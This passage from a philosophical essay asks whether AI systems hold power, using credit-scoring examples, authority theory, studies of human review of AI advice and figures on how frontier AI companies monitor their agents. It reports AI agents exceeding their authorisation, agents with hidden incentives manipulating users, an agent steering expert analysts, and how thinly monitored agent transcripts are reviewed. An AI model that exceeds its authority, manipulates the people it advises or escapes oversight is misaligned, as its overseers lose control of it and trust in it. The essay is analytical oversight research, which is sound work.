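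Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues could reply that a smoke alarm lacks most of the four qualities they list for such actors. The systems combine information from large populations, contain built-in value judgements, work in ways that even their designers can't fully interpret, and become so central to an institution that removing them is disruptive. The list helps, but an old-fashioned credit score arguably has three of the four qualities. It draws on millions of files, someone had to judge what counts as creditworthy, and German banks almost always follow it. But its designers can interpret how it works. The list therefore separates the new actors from old tools mainly by their opacity to their designers, which is a point about control.

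The article calls AI-as-actor a diagnostic frame, but elsewhere it makes the stronger claim that contemporary AI systems operate as "power-wielding entities in their own right". How people treat a system can't establish this, because people can organise their lives around something that has no power of its own, as sailors do with the tides.

### Lazar's three conditions

Lazar's test in *Automatic Authorities* is more demanding. Roughly speaking, A very likely has power over B if:

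- A can make a substantial difference to B;
- A could do otherwise; and
- no other agent effectively controls A.

Effective control is the practical ability to foresee, correct and stop what a system does, as distinct from the right to do so. A lender may own its software and have the right to change it, but employ no one who understands it well enough to do so safely.

Each condition excludes something the others allow. A hurricane can devastate a town and no one controls it, but it can't do otherwise. A clerk who reads out decisions her manager has already made could do otherwise by refusing, but the decisions affect the applicants whether or not she reads them out. A driverless train may be able to take many routes, but the control condition excludes it if someone is steering it from a control room.

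The conditions also show why unpredictability isn't enough to give a machine power. Suppose a lender draws the names of successful applicants out of a hat. The hat has no power over the applicants, even though nobody can foresee who will get a loan and the result makes a great difference to them. It takes in no information about them and can't do anything to change the result of the draw. The lender chose this procedure and could replace it tomorrow.

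Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* suggests that the people who design or deploy a system have the power if they effectively control it, and that the system may have it if they don't. His later paper, *Governing the Algorithmic City*, allows both to have power at once. Lazar says that AI systems that mediate between people are always tools for someone's power over others, but that some also exercise power themselves when they make decisions their designers and deployers can't foresee and control. The later account is better because control comes in degrees. A lender can fully control how much money it lends in a year while having little idea why its model picks one borrower over another.

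Lazar's work on explanation gives three reasons why people can't understand the systems that affect them. Companies keep the systems secret, the systems have too many parts for any one person to grasp, and machine learning produces patterns that even experts can't follow. Secrecy doesn't support the view that the machine is an actor with its own power, because it hides the system from applicants but leaves the company in control. The other two reasons can make the system hard for the company to understand too, which can weaken its control.

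### A scorecard, a self-updating model and an agent

The simplest case is a fixed scorecard. Suppose a lender gives 40 points for two years without a missed payment, 25 for five years in the same job, and 15 for using less than half of one's credit limit. It lends to anyone who scores at least 60. An applicant with no missed payments in two years, a new job and low card balances gets 40 + 15 = 55, so the software refuses her.

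The scorecard can substantially affect her as long as the lender follows it. But the lender has almost complete control over the scorecard, because an employee could work out every possible result by hand in advance and change any of the numbers. Under the control condition, the power is therefore the lender's.

It is harder to say whether the scorecard "could do otherwise." The scorecard would have returned a different answer for a different applicant, but by that standard a thermostat could also do otherwise, because it responds differently to different temperatures.

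Suppose the lender replaces the scorecard with a model that updates itself from the lender's own loans, and keeps the 10% cutoff from the earlier example. The lender has made 200 loans to people in their first year at a job, and 19 of them defaulted. The model puts the risk at 19/200, or 9.5%, so the lender approves such people. Of the next 20 borrowers in this group, 4 default instead of the expected 2 or so. The estimate rises to 23/220, or 10.5%, and the software starts refusing everyone in the group.

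Suppose also that this was bad luck and the true rate was 9.5%. With a gain of 300 on a good loan and a loss of 2,700 on a bad one, each loan to this group would have earned the lender 300 − 3,000 × 0.095 = 15 on average. But the lender no longer makes these loans, so the model gets no new data about the group and its estimate stays at 10.5%. People with new jobs can't borrow there, the lender misses out on the profit, and nobody chose this result or benefits from it.

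The self-updating model differs from the scorecard in that it can treat the same applicant differently from one month to the next. This still doesn't amount to much of an ability to do otherwise. The data changed the model, much as a flood changes the course of a river, and at no point did the model have refusal and approval before it as options to choose between for reasons. (Someone who accepts Harari's coffee machine as an agent will disagree, since this model learns too.)

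In this case, the degree of control depends on the lender. A careful lender tests each update before using it, watches approval rates for different groups and makes a few experimental loans to people it would normally refuse, so it would find the problem quickly. A careless lender lets the updates run and looks only at total profit. On a literal reading of Lazar's test, the same program comes closer to having power at the careless lender than at the careful one.

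That sounds odd but isn't absurd, since the SCHUFA ruling has a similar consequence: whether a score counts as a decision depends on what banks do with it. The more serious worry is that a company could get rid of its power by not paying attention. Lukes's point about the drug company applies here too. The careless bank could have found out, since lenders have long known that they never see how refused applicants would have repaid. If effective control includes control that a bank could easily have had, both banks have it.

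The hardest case is a language-model agent, a program built around a large language model that can use other software to carry out tasks. Suppose a lender uses one to handle loan applications. It can ask for a missing payslip, offer a smaller loan, pass the case to an employee or refuse the loan. The lender has told it to approve people who are likely to repay and to treat everyone fairly.

The agent can affect applicants in more ways than a score can, and instructions like these leave a lot open. For example, the lender may never have considered whether it is fair to ask a self-employed applicant for more documents than an employee, and the agent will in effect decide this each time it comes up.

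Lazar finds the same gap in how AI companies train their models. In one method, a copy of the model writes two answers to a question, and another copy ranks them against a list of written principles. The rankings guide further training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, drew its first list from sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The principles overlapped and conflicted, and none had priority, so the model did much of the interpreting itself and the company could not guarantee the results in advance. Lazar concludes that when such a model refuses a user's request, the company and the model both exercise power over that user. He regards ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases.

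Whether the agent could have done otherwise is less clear than whether it has control. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the agent may well treat two identical applications differently, but that isn't enough, since a coin can also land either way. A more promising interpretation is that something could have done otherwise if it considered several options, took one for a reason, and would have taken another if the reasons had favored it. Many philosophers think people could have this ability even if the laws of physics fix everything they do. If so, being a program doesn't disqualify an agent from having it.

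An agent may write out a comparison between refusing an application and asking for a payslip, then ask for the payslip, which looks like choosing for a reason. Researchers disagree about how faithfully such written reasoning reflects the process that produces the choice, and it is unclear whether an agent has reasons of its own or only reproduces the patterns of people who do. Someone who thinks power requires a will, in the sense of Kenny's two-way powers, can reasonably deny that the power is the agent's own, while someone who requires only Lazar's functional agency can reasonably accept that it is. This condition decides the case, and more information about the lender wouldn't settle whether it is met.

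The lender has only partial control over the agent. It can restrict the agent's tools, cap the size of the loans it offers and read its records. These measures work only if the agent stays within its limits, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had sometimes exceeded their authorisation. Such incidents show that a company can have the right to set limits on an agent without effectively controlling it, though a lender may still be able to control an agent with a short list of permitted actions.

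The lender's agent is therefore a much better candidate for having power than the scorecard or the self-updating model, but its power would cover only the choices the lender left open. The lender would still have power over the applicant, because it can decide what to leave open and how much it is willing to lend.

### Who gets the blame

Some critics think this way of talking is harmful because it lets people escape responsibility. The writer Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that breaks the link between those who make a decision and those who suffer from it. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), he describes an airline gate agent who has to tell a passenger that she can't board. The passenger can shout at him, but he didn't make the policy and can't change it, and her complaint never reaches anyone who can. Davies holds that people can be accountable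 for a decision only to the extent that they can change it.

Loan software fits this description well. An employee who tells an applicant that "the system" refused her may believe it. But a manager chose the cutoff and never has to speak to her. If writers then say that power has passed to AI bureaucrats, they give the manager an excuse to avoid responsibility for the refusal.

People looking for a human to blame may settle on the nearest one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, a human operator with little control can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of an Air France airliner. At a lender,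 the person blamed would probably be a junior employee who approved what the software recommended.

Davies and Elish give good reasons for looking past the software and the person working alongside it, to those who designed the arrangement. But sometimes that search finds no one who chose the harm. No one at the lender decided to shut out people with new jobs, and possibly no one at the card companies decided to favour customers with half-used limits. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe a "responsibility gap", in which a system makes consequential decisions and nobody is fully responsible for them. An investigator who looks only for a guilty person may find none, close the case and leave the software running.

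In a passage Lazar quotes, the philosopher John Dewey wrote in 1926 that when a physical tool becomes a master, it does so "not because it has a will but because man has not". The self-updating credit model is a small example. It had no will, but it shut people out because those who could have corrected it weren't monitoring it.

Such effects may be easier to change than Hayward's housing market, where thousands of families and firms would have had to act differently. Lazar thinks this is an important difference between algorithms and older social structures. An algorithm can shape the lives of millions of people, as a structure does, but it is a distinct thing that identifiable people can alter. In the example, a manager could order some test loans to people with new jobs, and a regulator could require her to. Neither would first have to establish whose fault the refusals were, or whether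 the model had any power of its own.

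## Does a human who signs off keep the power?

A lender that distrusts its software can have an employee approve every refusal before the letter goes out. The employee then has the right to decide, and the lender can truthfully tell applicants that a person made the decision. But she may not have much power over the applicants, because she may sign without forming her own view.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

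The same problem arises in companies that use no software. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders formally control a company's board, for example, but the board may follow the top executives, who often approve whatever their divisions propose.

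Their model has a principal (the boss) and an agent who looks for projects on her behalf. All the projects look alike until someone investigates them, and at least one would be a disaster. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the agent does with probability e. If the principal is informed, she picks the project she likes best and can ignore the agent. If only the agent is informed, he proposes the project he likes best and she approves it, because choosing blindly would be worse. He then has real authority without formal authority, which happens with probability (1 − E)e.

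The principal's expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

B is what she gains from her favourite project, so EB covers the cases in which she is informed. The second term covers the cases in which only the agent is informed. The number α, above 0 and at most 1, measures how well his interests match hers, and his favourite project brings her αB on average. If neither of them is informed, no project goes ahead and she gains nothing. The last term, g(E), is the effort she puts into her own investigation, which rises more and more steeply the closer she tries to get to certainty.

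Suppose a reviewer at the lender receives 1,000 files a month and has time to form an independent view on 100 of them, so E = 0.1. The software always has a recommendation, so e = 1. It therefore has real authority over (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9 of the files, or 900. Suppose also that she would agree with the software 80% of the time if she studied the files. Of the 900 she doesn't study, 720 end as she would have wanted, and the other 180 are decisions she signs but would have reversed if she had studied them.

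Her record won't show this. She approves the software's recommendations on 80 of the files she studies and on all the files she doesn't, so she approves 980 and overturns 20. A colleague who studied all 1,000 recommendations of a better system, and agreed with 98% of them, would have the same record. So a lender that reports how often its staff overturn the software reveals little about who decides. It would learn more by slipping in some recommendations it knows are wrong. The first reviewer would catch about one in ten of these, and the second would catch most of them.

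The model also explains why a sensible reviewer might stop checking. If she would agree with the system on 80% of files, studying one more file improves the outcome one time in five. At 98% agreement, it does so one time in fifty. Suppose studying a file is worth her effort only when the chance of correcting a mistake is above one in ten. Then checking is worthwhile with the first system but not with the second, so her reason to check weakens as the system improves. But this calculation works only if she knows how often she would agree. Once she stops studying files, she can't tell whether that rate has fallen, perhaps because the vendor has updated the system.

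Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including overload and urgency. An outside examiner who first sees a doctoral thesis when it is finished usually has to accept it, even if she would have objected a year earlier.

They also describe an arrangement in which the agent acts first and the principal can overrule him later. She will do so only if letting the decision stand would cost her more than reversing it. If correcting a wrongly refused loan takes staff time worth 50 and the loan would have earned 40, the bank will let the refusal stand, even though it has the right to reverse it and everyone there would agree that it was a mistake.

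### An agent without a career

Aghion and Tirole's agent may prefer a project because it is less work or looks good to his next employer, and α is below 1 for reasons like these. A credit model has no such personal interests, but its recommendations can still diverge from what the lender wants because its builders chose unsuitable data or gave it too narrow a goal. For example, a model that predicts only who will default doesn't account for the lender's wish to keep a loyal customer. The source of the mismatch makes little difference to a reviewer deciding whether to rely on the recommendation.

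The analogy is weaker when it comes to motivation. In the model, the agent investigates less if he expects the principal to overrule him, which is one of the main reasons for her to give up formal authority. Software scores files the same way however often it is overruled, so a lender can check it as much as it likes and has one less reason to give up the final say.

A third difference makes the lender's position worse. A boss can redesign her subordinate's pay or retrain him. Park (2026) points out in *Behavioural feasible set* that an organisation using a commercial language model cannot control the training that determined which recommendations the model will readily make. It can rewrite its instructions to the model, but they work only within limits set by the vendor. To test this, Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, gave 20 business dilemmas, each with two options,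 to versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after training in values such as honesty and avoiding harm. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances justified it.

Park concludes that such a system can gain real authority even if managers still give final approval. That seems right as Aghion and Tirole define real authority, which belongs to whoever's information determines the decision. But this doesn't mean the system has power of its own. If the vendor's training determines which options a manager sees, at least part of the power she lost has gone to the vendor, just as judges who used COMPAS lost some of theirs to the company behind it.

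### Handing over decisions and handing over trust

Some writers on AI risk distinguish two kinds of handoff to AI systems. In a decision handoff, AI systems make the decisions in practice, even if a human still signs off on them. In a trust handoff, people put AI systems in a position where the systems could do serious harm if they chose to.

Someone who writes software with an AI agent can, on a small scale, hand over decisions to it or place trust in it. A programmer who describes what she wants, then accepts with a keystroke every suggestion that isn't plainly absurd, has handed over the decisions about how her program works. A second programmer may make all those decisions herself and let the agent write the code. If the agent is skilled enough to hide a security flaw that she would miss, she is trusting it not to.

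In a large decision handoff, a government committee might formally command a system far more capable than its members. The system negotiates a treaty with another country's AI, and the committee approves the treaty without discussion because the system has talked its members out of every earlier objection. In a large trust handoff, thousands of copies of a system might write an AI company's code, help run its network security, advise its leaders and design its next model. The leaders may still make every important decision, but they might not be able to stop the system if it turned against them.

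Using the credit model to decide 900 applications a month is a decision handoff with very little trust handoff. The model can refuse people who would have repaid, which hurts both the lender and the applicants. But it can only return a number, so it can't move money or hide what it has done.

Critics say the idea of a trust handoff is vague. A company's employees could wreck it if they all agreed to, yet nobody would say that the shareholders handed over trust on a particular day. Trust handoffs do come in degrees, and people may disagree about whether one has happened. But shareholders are fairly safe because a thousand employees with different interests are unlikely to agree on sabotage. A thousand copies of one model are much more likely to behave alike, so the comparison is less reassuring about AI systems.

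### What reviewers do in experiments

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial published on 27 October 2026 by Anthropic researchers Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin, measured how far an AI agent can steer the expert who is supposed to be in charge of it. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, the researchers recruited 61 analysts with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect. Fifty worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and eleven chose to work without AI. Each analyst advised a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand an advisory programme for its members.

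Before making a recommendation, the analysts had to make four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. For example, they could measure productivity by harvest per hectare or by harvest relative to costs. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* explains that a coin flip determined which option the agent would argue for. The analysts didn't know that the agent had a preference. It had to make its case without misleading them and change its position if the evidence went against it.

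The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected without any influence. The rate ranged from 81% for the choice of which farms to include to 92% for the measure of productivity, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*. Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent gave its view switched 60% of the time when it disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed.

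Dahl measures A's power over B by how much A's action changes the probability of what B does. This measure works well here because the coin flip rules out other explanations for the change. Analysts picked a given option about 86% of the time when the agent argued for it and 14% of the time when it argued against it, a difference of 0.72. The difference was much smaller for the final recommendation, at 0.18. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. By then the analysts could compare calculated results with a threshold that the cooperative had set. They resisted the agent more when they had something besides its argument to rely on, although the agent had already influenced the methods behind those results.

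Few of them seem to have noticed. Afterwards, 77% used the agent's arguments in at least one explanation of their choices, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. About half (52%) thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's, but Obozrevatel reports that the agent had swayed this group about as much as the others.

The trial exaggerates what happens in an ordinary office. The researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences to measure the effect, and they used only one task, according to UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases*. Both options were always defensible, so an analyst who gave way wasn't making an error. An analyst with no strong view on how to weight farms may reasonably go along with a colleague who has one. The agent may even have helped. Three of the 50 analysts who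 used it made serious methodological mistakes, compared with six of the eleven who worked alone, and its users took a median of 65 minutes instead of 90. But the eleven had chosen to work alone and had less experience on average, so the agent may not have caused these differences.

The agent had real authority over most of the choices of method. But the researchers set its preferences by tossing a coin, so they controlled it during the trial. In ordinary use, an agent may instead favour one method because of some accident in its training, and steer thousands of analysts towards it without anyone having chosen that method.

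Bad advice can also influence people without lowering their opinion of the adviser. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants discussed financial or emotional decisions with AI agents, some of which had hidden incentives to steer them toward bad choices. After talking to these manipulative agents, people rated the harmful options higher and the best options lower than before. Yet they found the manipulative agents about as sound and informative as the honest ones, so a reviewer who relied on her impression of an adviser would have had little warning.

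Experience offers only limited protection against misleading information. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers who interpreted cases with and without a computer aid. The six most skilled readers missed more of the difficult cancers when they used it. The same article describes a study in which estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience valued homes after seeing listing prices that researchers had manipulated. The prices influenced the agents as much as they influenced students. The students admitted this, but most of the agents insisted they had relied on their judgement of the property.

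Reviewers may also miss the discrimination that regulators want them to catch. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy advice from an AI system on whom to hire or lend to. They were about as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Discrimination is a pattern across many decisions, so someone looking at one applicant at a time may see nothing wrong with any single decision.

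In other studies, people improved automated decisions. In *Machine + Man* (2020), a field experiment with lenders that used an AI credit model, Anna Costello, Andrea Down and Mihir Mehta let a randomly chosen group adjust the model's output using their own judgement. These lenders' portfolios later performed better than the other lenders'.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff at a public agency answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect, and use a risk score to help decide which to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores, and nobody told the staff which ones. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that the staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

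The Allegheny staff had heard the caller's account, which the score didn't include, so they could notice when the two didn't fit. The analysts in Anthropic's trial had no such check, because they worked from the same data as their agent, which had often interpreted it before they did. Similarly, a loan officer who has met the applicant can compare the software's reasons for a refusal with what the applicant said, while one who sees only those reasons and the applicant's file cannot.

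### Reviewing AI agents at AI companies

AI companies now face the reviewer's problem on a much larger scale, because AI agents do much of the work on their next models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what the companies have disclosed about this. The researchers work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They divide the handoff to AI into carrying out the work, reviewing it and making the decisions.

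In November 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude models had written more than 90% of the code it adds to its own software. This is weak evidence of power, since a secretary may type every letter without deciding what to write in any of them. A more relevant figure is the 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads", up from less than 1% in February 2026. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise it, correct its course and approve the result. People therefore have formal authority over that 26% by definition, but how much real authority they have is an open question.

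Review has shrunk to a tiny share. At Anthropic, other AI systems monitor the agents and flag suspicious transcripts, which are the records of what an agent did. They flag about 100,000 a week, and people read about 50 of those. Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, but it says that the monitors flag one or two in every thousand. Pistillo and colleagues work backwards from this:

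100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million transcripts a week

100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 100 million transcripts a week

Fifty out of 50 million is 0.0001%, and fifty out of 100 million is 0.00005%. OpenAI's own reporting implies that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding agents' records went to a person for review. The paper's headline claim that people review less than 0.01% of what the agents do comes from these figures.

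The claim covers only dedicated safety review, so it leaves out engineers who read work they asked an agent to do. The monitors and further AI filtering also select the 50 transcripts that look most worrying. If they are chosen well, these could reveal more than 50,000 random ones. But the review then depends almost entirely on the monitors, which may have the same blind spots as the agents they watch.

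All these numbers come from the companies, which choose what to measure and publish. Anthropic's monitoring figures cover only its most-used internal platform. Outsiders have had limited success in checking such claims. According to Pistillo and colleagues, most of the decisive evidence was blacked out in the published version of the most thorough independent assessment of Anthropic so far. Apollo isn't neutral either, because it wants governments to require more disclosure and has tested monitoring systems for both companies.

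The companies have handed over decision-making less than any other part of the work. Pistillo and colleagues found that people still make the major go/no-go decisions, such as whether to release a model, and set the overall direction of research. In one Anthropic project, however, the only meaningful human contribution was setting the direction, and the agents designed every experiment.

Pistillo and colleagues warn that a human may sign off on a decision without really making it, and they cite both Aghion and Tirole and Anthropic's trial in support. The trial is suggestive, but its conditions were quite different from those of a release decision. Its analysts spent about an hour on a made-up problem with a single adviser, while executives can take weeks over a release and consult people who disagree with one another. Consulting several people is a real safeguard as long as they have independent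 sources of information. If the safety team, the product team and the outside consultants all used the same model to prepare their reports, the executives may be getting that model's opinion in all three.

People can also keep every go/no-go decision and still place a great deal of trust in AI systems. If AI agents write nearly all of a company's code and AI systems also monitor them, the agents could do considerable damage before anyone asks an executive to approve anything.

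### What a real review requires

The policy scholar Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight often make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found two faults. The policies rely on people to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests people can't do reliably. They also create an impression of safety, which helps agencies justify using faulty algorithms and lets both agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that using one is appropriate and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

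Green's second point holds even if one is more optimistic about reviewers than he is. The employee who signs 900 unread files is the kind of person Elish expects to take the blame. On the first point, the Allegheny study suggests that Green's pessimism doesn't apply everywhere, and that how an organisation sets up the reviewer's job matters a great deal. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, propose a standard for research teams that also suits a bank. Under this standard, approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and genuinely override the recommendation or pass it to someone else.

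A reviewer needs evidence besides the system's own output. Zheng and colleagues note that explanations and confidence scores haven't reliably improved the decisions people and AI make together. A loan reviewer could speak to the applicant, or read the file before seeing the recommendation. To detect discrimination, she would need figures for whole groups of applicants, which no individual file contains.

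Time is the easiest requirement to calculate and probably the one organisations most often neglect. If forming a view takes 20 minutes, 1,000 files take 333 hours, or about a month's work for two full-time employees. A lender that gives one person a month to review them has decided in advance that she won't read them all. The problem is worse in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review 50 a week. At that pace they would need 100 weeks, though they could presumably speed up. Finding a problem quickly isn't enough to stop it quickly. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

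A competent reviewer has to understand the system's weaknesses as well as the subject. The skilled mammogram readers knew how to find cancers, but they couldn't use that skill to predict when the computer aid was likely to miss one. Staff who always judge cases with the software may also lose, or never acquire, the skill to correct it.

The reviewer must also be free to overrule the software. Suppose a bank requires her to write a justification each time she reverses the software's decision, but not when she approves it. Her managers also ask about every loan she grants against the software's decision that ends in default. Nobody asks about the refused applicants who would have repaid. She then has a good reason to agree with the software even when she has studied the file and thinks the decision is wrong.

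A reviewer who can't meet all these conditions for every file can still demand proof before signing. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that an uninformed principal can sometimes use her formal authority by refusing to approve any project until the agent proves it isn't harmful. This works only if she can verify the proof. A reviewer could, for instance, reject every refusal based on a missed payment unless the file contains the original lender's record of it. This check takes seconds and would have caught the false entry that an earlier lender reported by mistake.

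An organisation can test whether its reviewers are really deciding by planting errors and seeing whether they catch them. American airport security does this by adding images of fictitious weapons to the screens of staff who X-ray luggage. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that AI companies do the same, including with flawed proposals for decisions that only people may make. They report that no company has published such a test of its human reviewers. The results would probably make reviewers look somewhat better than they usually are, because people check more carefully when they suspect a test.

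## How do rulers, officials and companies come to hold power, and does the comparison fit AI?

Almost everyone who holds power, including kings and presidents, got it from other people and could lose it in the same way. People also granted AI whatever influence it has and could withdraw it. For example, a lender whose reviewers sign every refusal unread could still scrap its software and go back to loan officers. A defender of the instrument view may conclude that AI therefore has no real power, but by that reasoning kings and presidents have none either.

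### Subjects who could all disobey

The French magistrate Étienne de La Boétie wrote about this dependence around 1550, in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*. He observed that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands of his own, so his subjects must supply the others he uses to spy on them and beat them. La Boétie thought they could bring him down without fighting, just by refusing to serve him.

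He also asked why this so rarely happens. Part of his answer is habit, since people born under a tyrant take their condition for granted. The rest is patronage, which gives many people something to lose if the tyrant falls. Five or six favourites share his profits, six hundred people profit under them, and six thousand more hold posts under the six hundred.

The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that the governed always outnumber their governors and so have more force, which leaves the governors with nothing to support them but opinion. A Roman emperor could force unarmed subjects to obey, but he had to persuade his guards. Hume added that fear can't be the whole explanation. One man can't hurt many people with his own hands, so a subject who fears him is afraid of what other people will do on his orders.

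A small example shows why the subjects may go on obeying even if they all hate the ruler. Suppose he taxes each of 1,000 subjects 20 a year. He can punish at most 50 people who refuse to pay, and each person punished loses 100. If n people refuse, where n is at least 50, each has a 50/n chance of punishment and an expected loss of 5,000/n. Refusing is worthwhile only if this is less than 20, so more than 250 people have to refuse together. A lone rebel would lose 100 to save 20. But if all 1,000 refused, each would expect to lose only 5, and nobody would want to start paying again. The ruler's ability to punish is the same in both situations, so whether people obey depends on what each expects the others to do.

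Anyone who says that people could withdraw a power therefore has to specify which people. A ruler's subjects could end his power together, but none of them can do it alone, and he has real power over each of them. A refused loan applicant is in much the same position as a single subject. The lender's managers, however, can drop the model at one meeting. If only their company uses it, its influence lasts only as long as they want, which is a good reason to say that the power is theirs. If hundreds of lenders rely on the same model, no single manager can end its influence.

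### Recognition, rules and grades

People can grant status as well as obedience. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the philosopher John Searle describes "status functions", which a person or thing can perform only because people collectively recognise it as having a certain status. A piece of paper can buy food because people accept it as money, and a woman can veto laws because they accept her as president. This acceptance doesn't require approval, since even citizens who loathe the president recognise her veto. Statuses like hers carry rights and duties, which Searle calls deontic powers.

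The output of loan software has a status of this kind. When the model returns "refuse", the bank and the applicant both treat this as the bank's refusal. But the rights to lend money and sue for repayment belong to the bank, not the model. The model's output is more like a president's signature, which is a means of using power, than like the president, who holds it.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained how the law grants power in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Some legal rules impose duties, such as the duty not to steal, while others confer powers, such as the power to make a will. If a will requires two witnesses, signing it without them is not a crime, but the will has no effect. Similar rules give judges the power to sentence offenders. Hart used such rules to argue against the theory that law rests on a habit of obeying someone. Suppose King Rex dies after people have obeyed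 him for decades. Nobody has a habit of obeying his son yet, so if the son's first order is already law, a rule of succession must have given him the right to issue it.

Most officials get their power from rules, which makes it easier to withdraw than a tyrant's. A parliament can abolish an agency by passing a law, without having to persuade each citizen to stop obeying the agency. But the right to withdraw power is less useful to someone who can't judge how the official is using it. The sociologist Max Weber noticed a century ago that a minister facing trained civil servants is like an amateur facing experts.

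Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that delegation to central banks, courts and regulators works because those who delegate can monitor the institution, assess its performance and revoke its mandate. He expects this relationship to reverse with an AI system far more capable than any person, because the system would understand the legislature much better than the legislature understood it. He adds that audits, appeals and the power of dismissal normally back each other up, but would begin to fail together if they all depended on people understanding a system that nobody could understand.

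Rost is writing about a hypothetical superintelligence. His argument applies only weakly to a credit model, because a lender can count how many borrowers default without following the model's reasoning. The argument is more relevant to advice whose results appear late or can't be compared with anything, such as advice on a treaty.

In *The Forms of Power* (1990), the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg describes how people can gain power without being formally granted it. He considers a teacher who gives a student a low grade. The grade matters mainly because universities and employers will later treat it as a reason to turn the student away. Wartenberg calls this an alignment, meaning that other people control things the student needs and act in line with the teacher's judgement. These people may never have met the teacher or meant to give her any power.

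A credit score works the same way. SCHUFA can't refuse anyone a loan, but German banks turn away almost everyone with a low score. Phone companies respond to credit assessments too, as CK learned when she applied for a €10 contract. No one formally granted this power, so there is no formal way to revoke it. Suppose 18 of the 20 lenders in a city reject everyone below a certain score. If one of the 18 stops using the score, an applicant below the line can try three lenders instead of two, but the other 17 will still reject her.

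The bureau is like the teacher, and the score is like the grade. Employers who rely on grades give power to teachers, not to the grades themselves. An AI agent that read each file and decided for itself how to rate the applicant would be more like the teacher. If many lenders acted on its ratings, it would clearly make a substantial difference to applicants. Whether it had power of its own would then depend on the rest of Lazar's test, which asks whether it could do otherwise and whether anyone effectively controlled it.

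### Is a company an agent?

Companies are the closest precedent for AI systems that hold power, because they aren't human but the law treats them as persons. A legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a company is anything more than the people in it. According to the fiction theory, only the people are real, and the company is a name used for legal convenience. In 1819, US Chief Justice John Marshall described a corporation as an artificial being that exists only "in contemplation of law". According to the real-entity theory, which the German jurist Otto von Gierke defended, groups have a life and will of their own, and the law merely recognises them.

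The two theories differ on how far the law can withdraw a company's power. If the law creates the company, it can also abolish it. If the group exists independently of the law, a court that strikes the company off the register ends its legal rights, but the organisation may still be able to act, as criminal gangs do without being registered.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend a modern version of the real-entity view in *Group Agency* (2011). Their main evidence is a puzzle about voting. Suppose a bank's credit committee lends only to applicants with both enough income and a good payment history, and its three members judge one applicant as follows.

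| | Enough income? | Good history? | Lend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects the loan that follows from them. To be consistent, the committee has to go against a majority on either a condition or the loan. If it votes on the two conditions and applies its rule to the results, it will lend, even though two of its three members think it should refuse.

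List and Pettit conclude that a group that keeps its views consistent over time, and acts on them, is an agent in its own right. The committee's view still depends entirely on what its members think and how they combine their votes, but someone who knew only each member's opinion about the loan would predict the wrong decision.

List extends the comparison to machines in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Companies and some AI systems are both non-human things that pursue goals and affect society. He tentatively suggests that certain AI systems could one day bear responsibility and have limited legal rights. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can act as moral agents or someone else has accepted the liability.

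The comparison is less helpful for deciding whether something with no people in it can hold power. The committee has a view of its own, but three people had to form opinions before it could, and any of them could have resigned or called a journalist.

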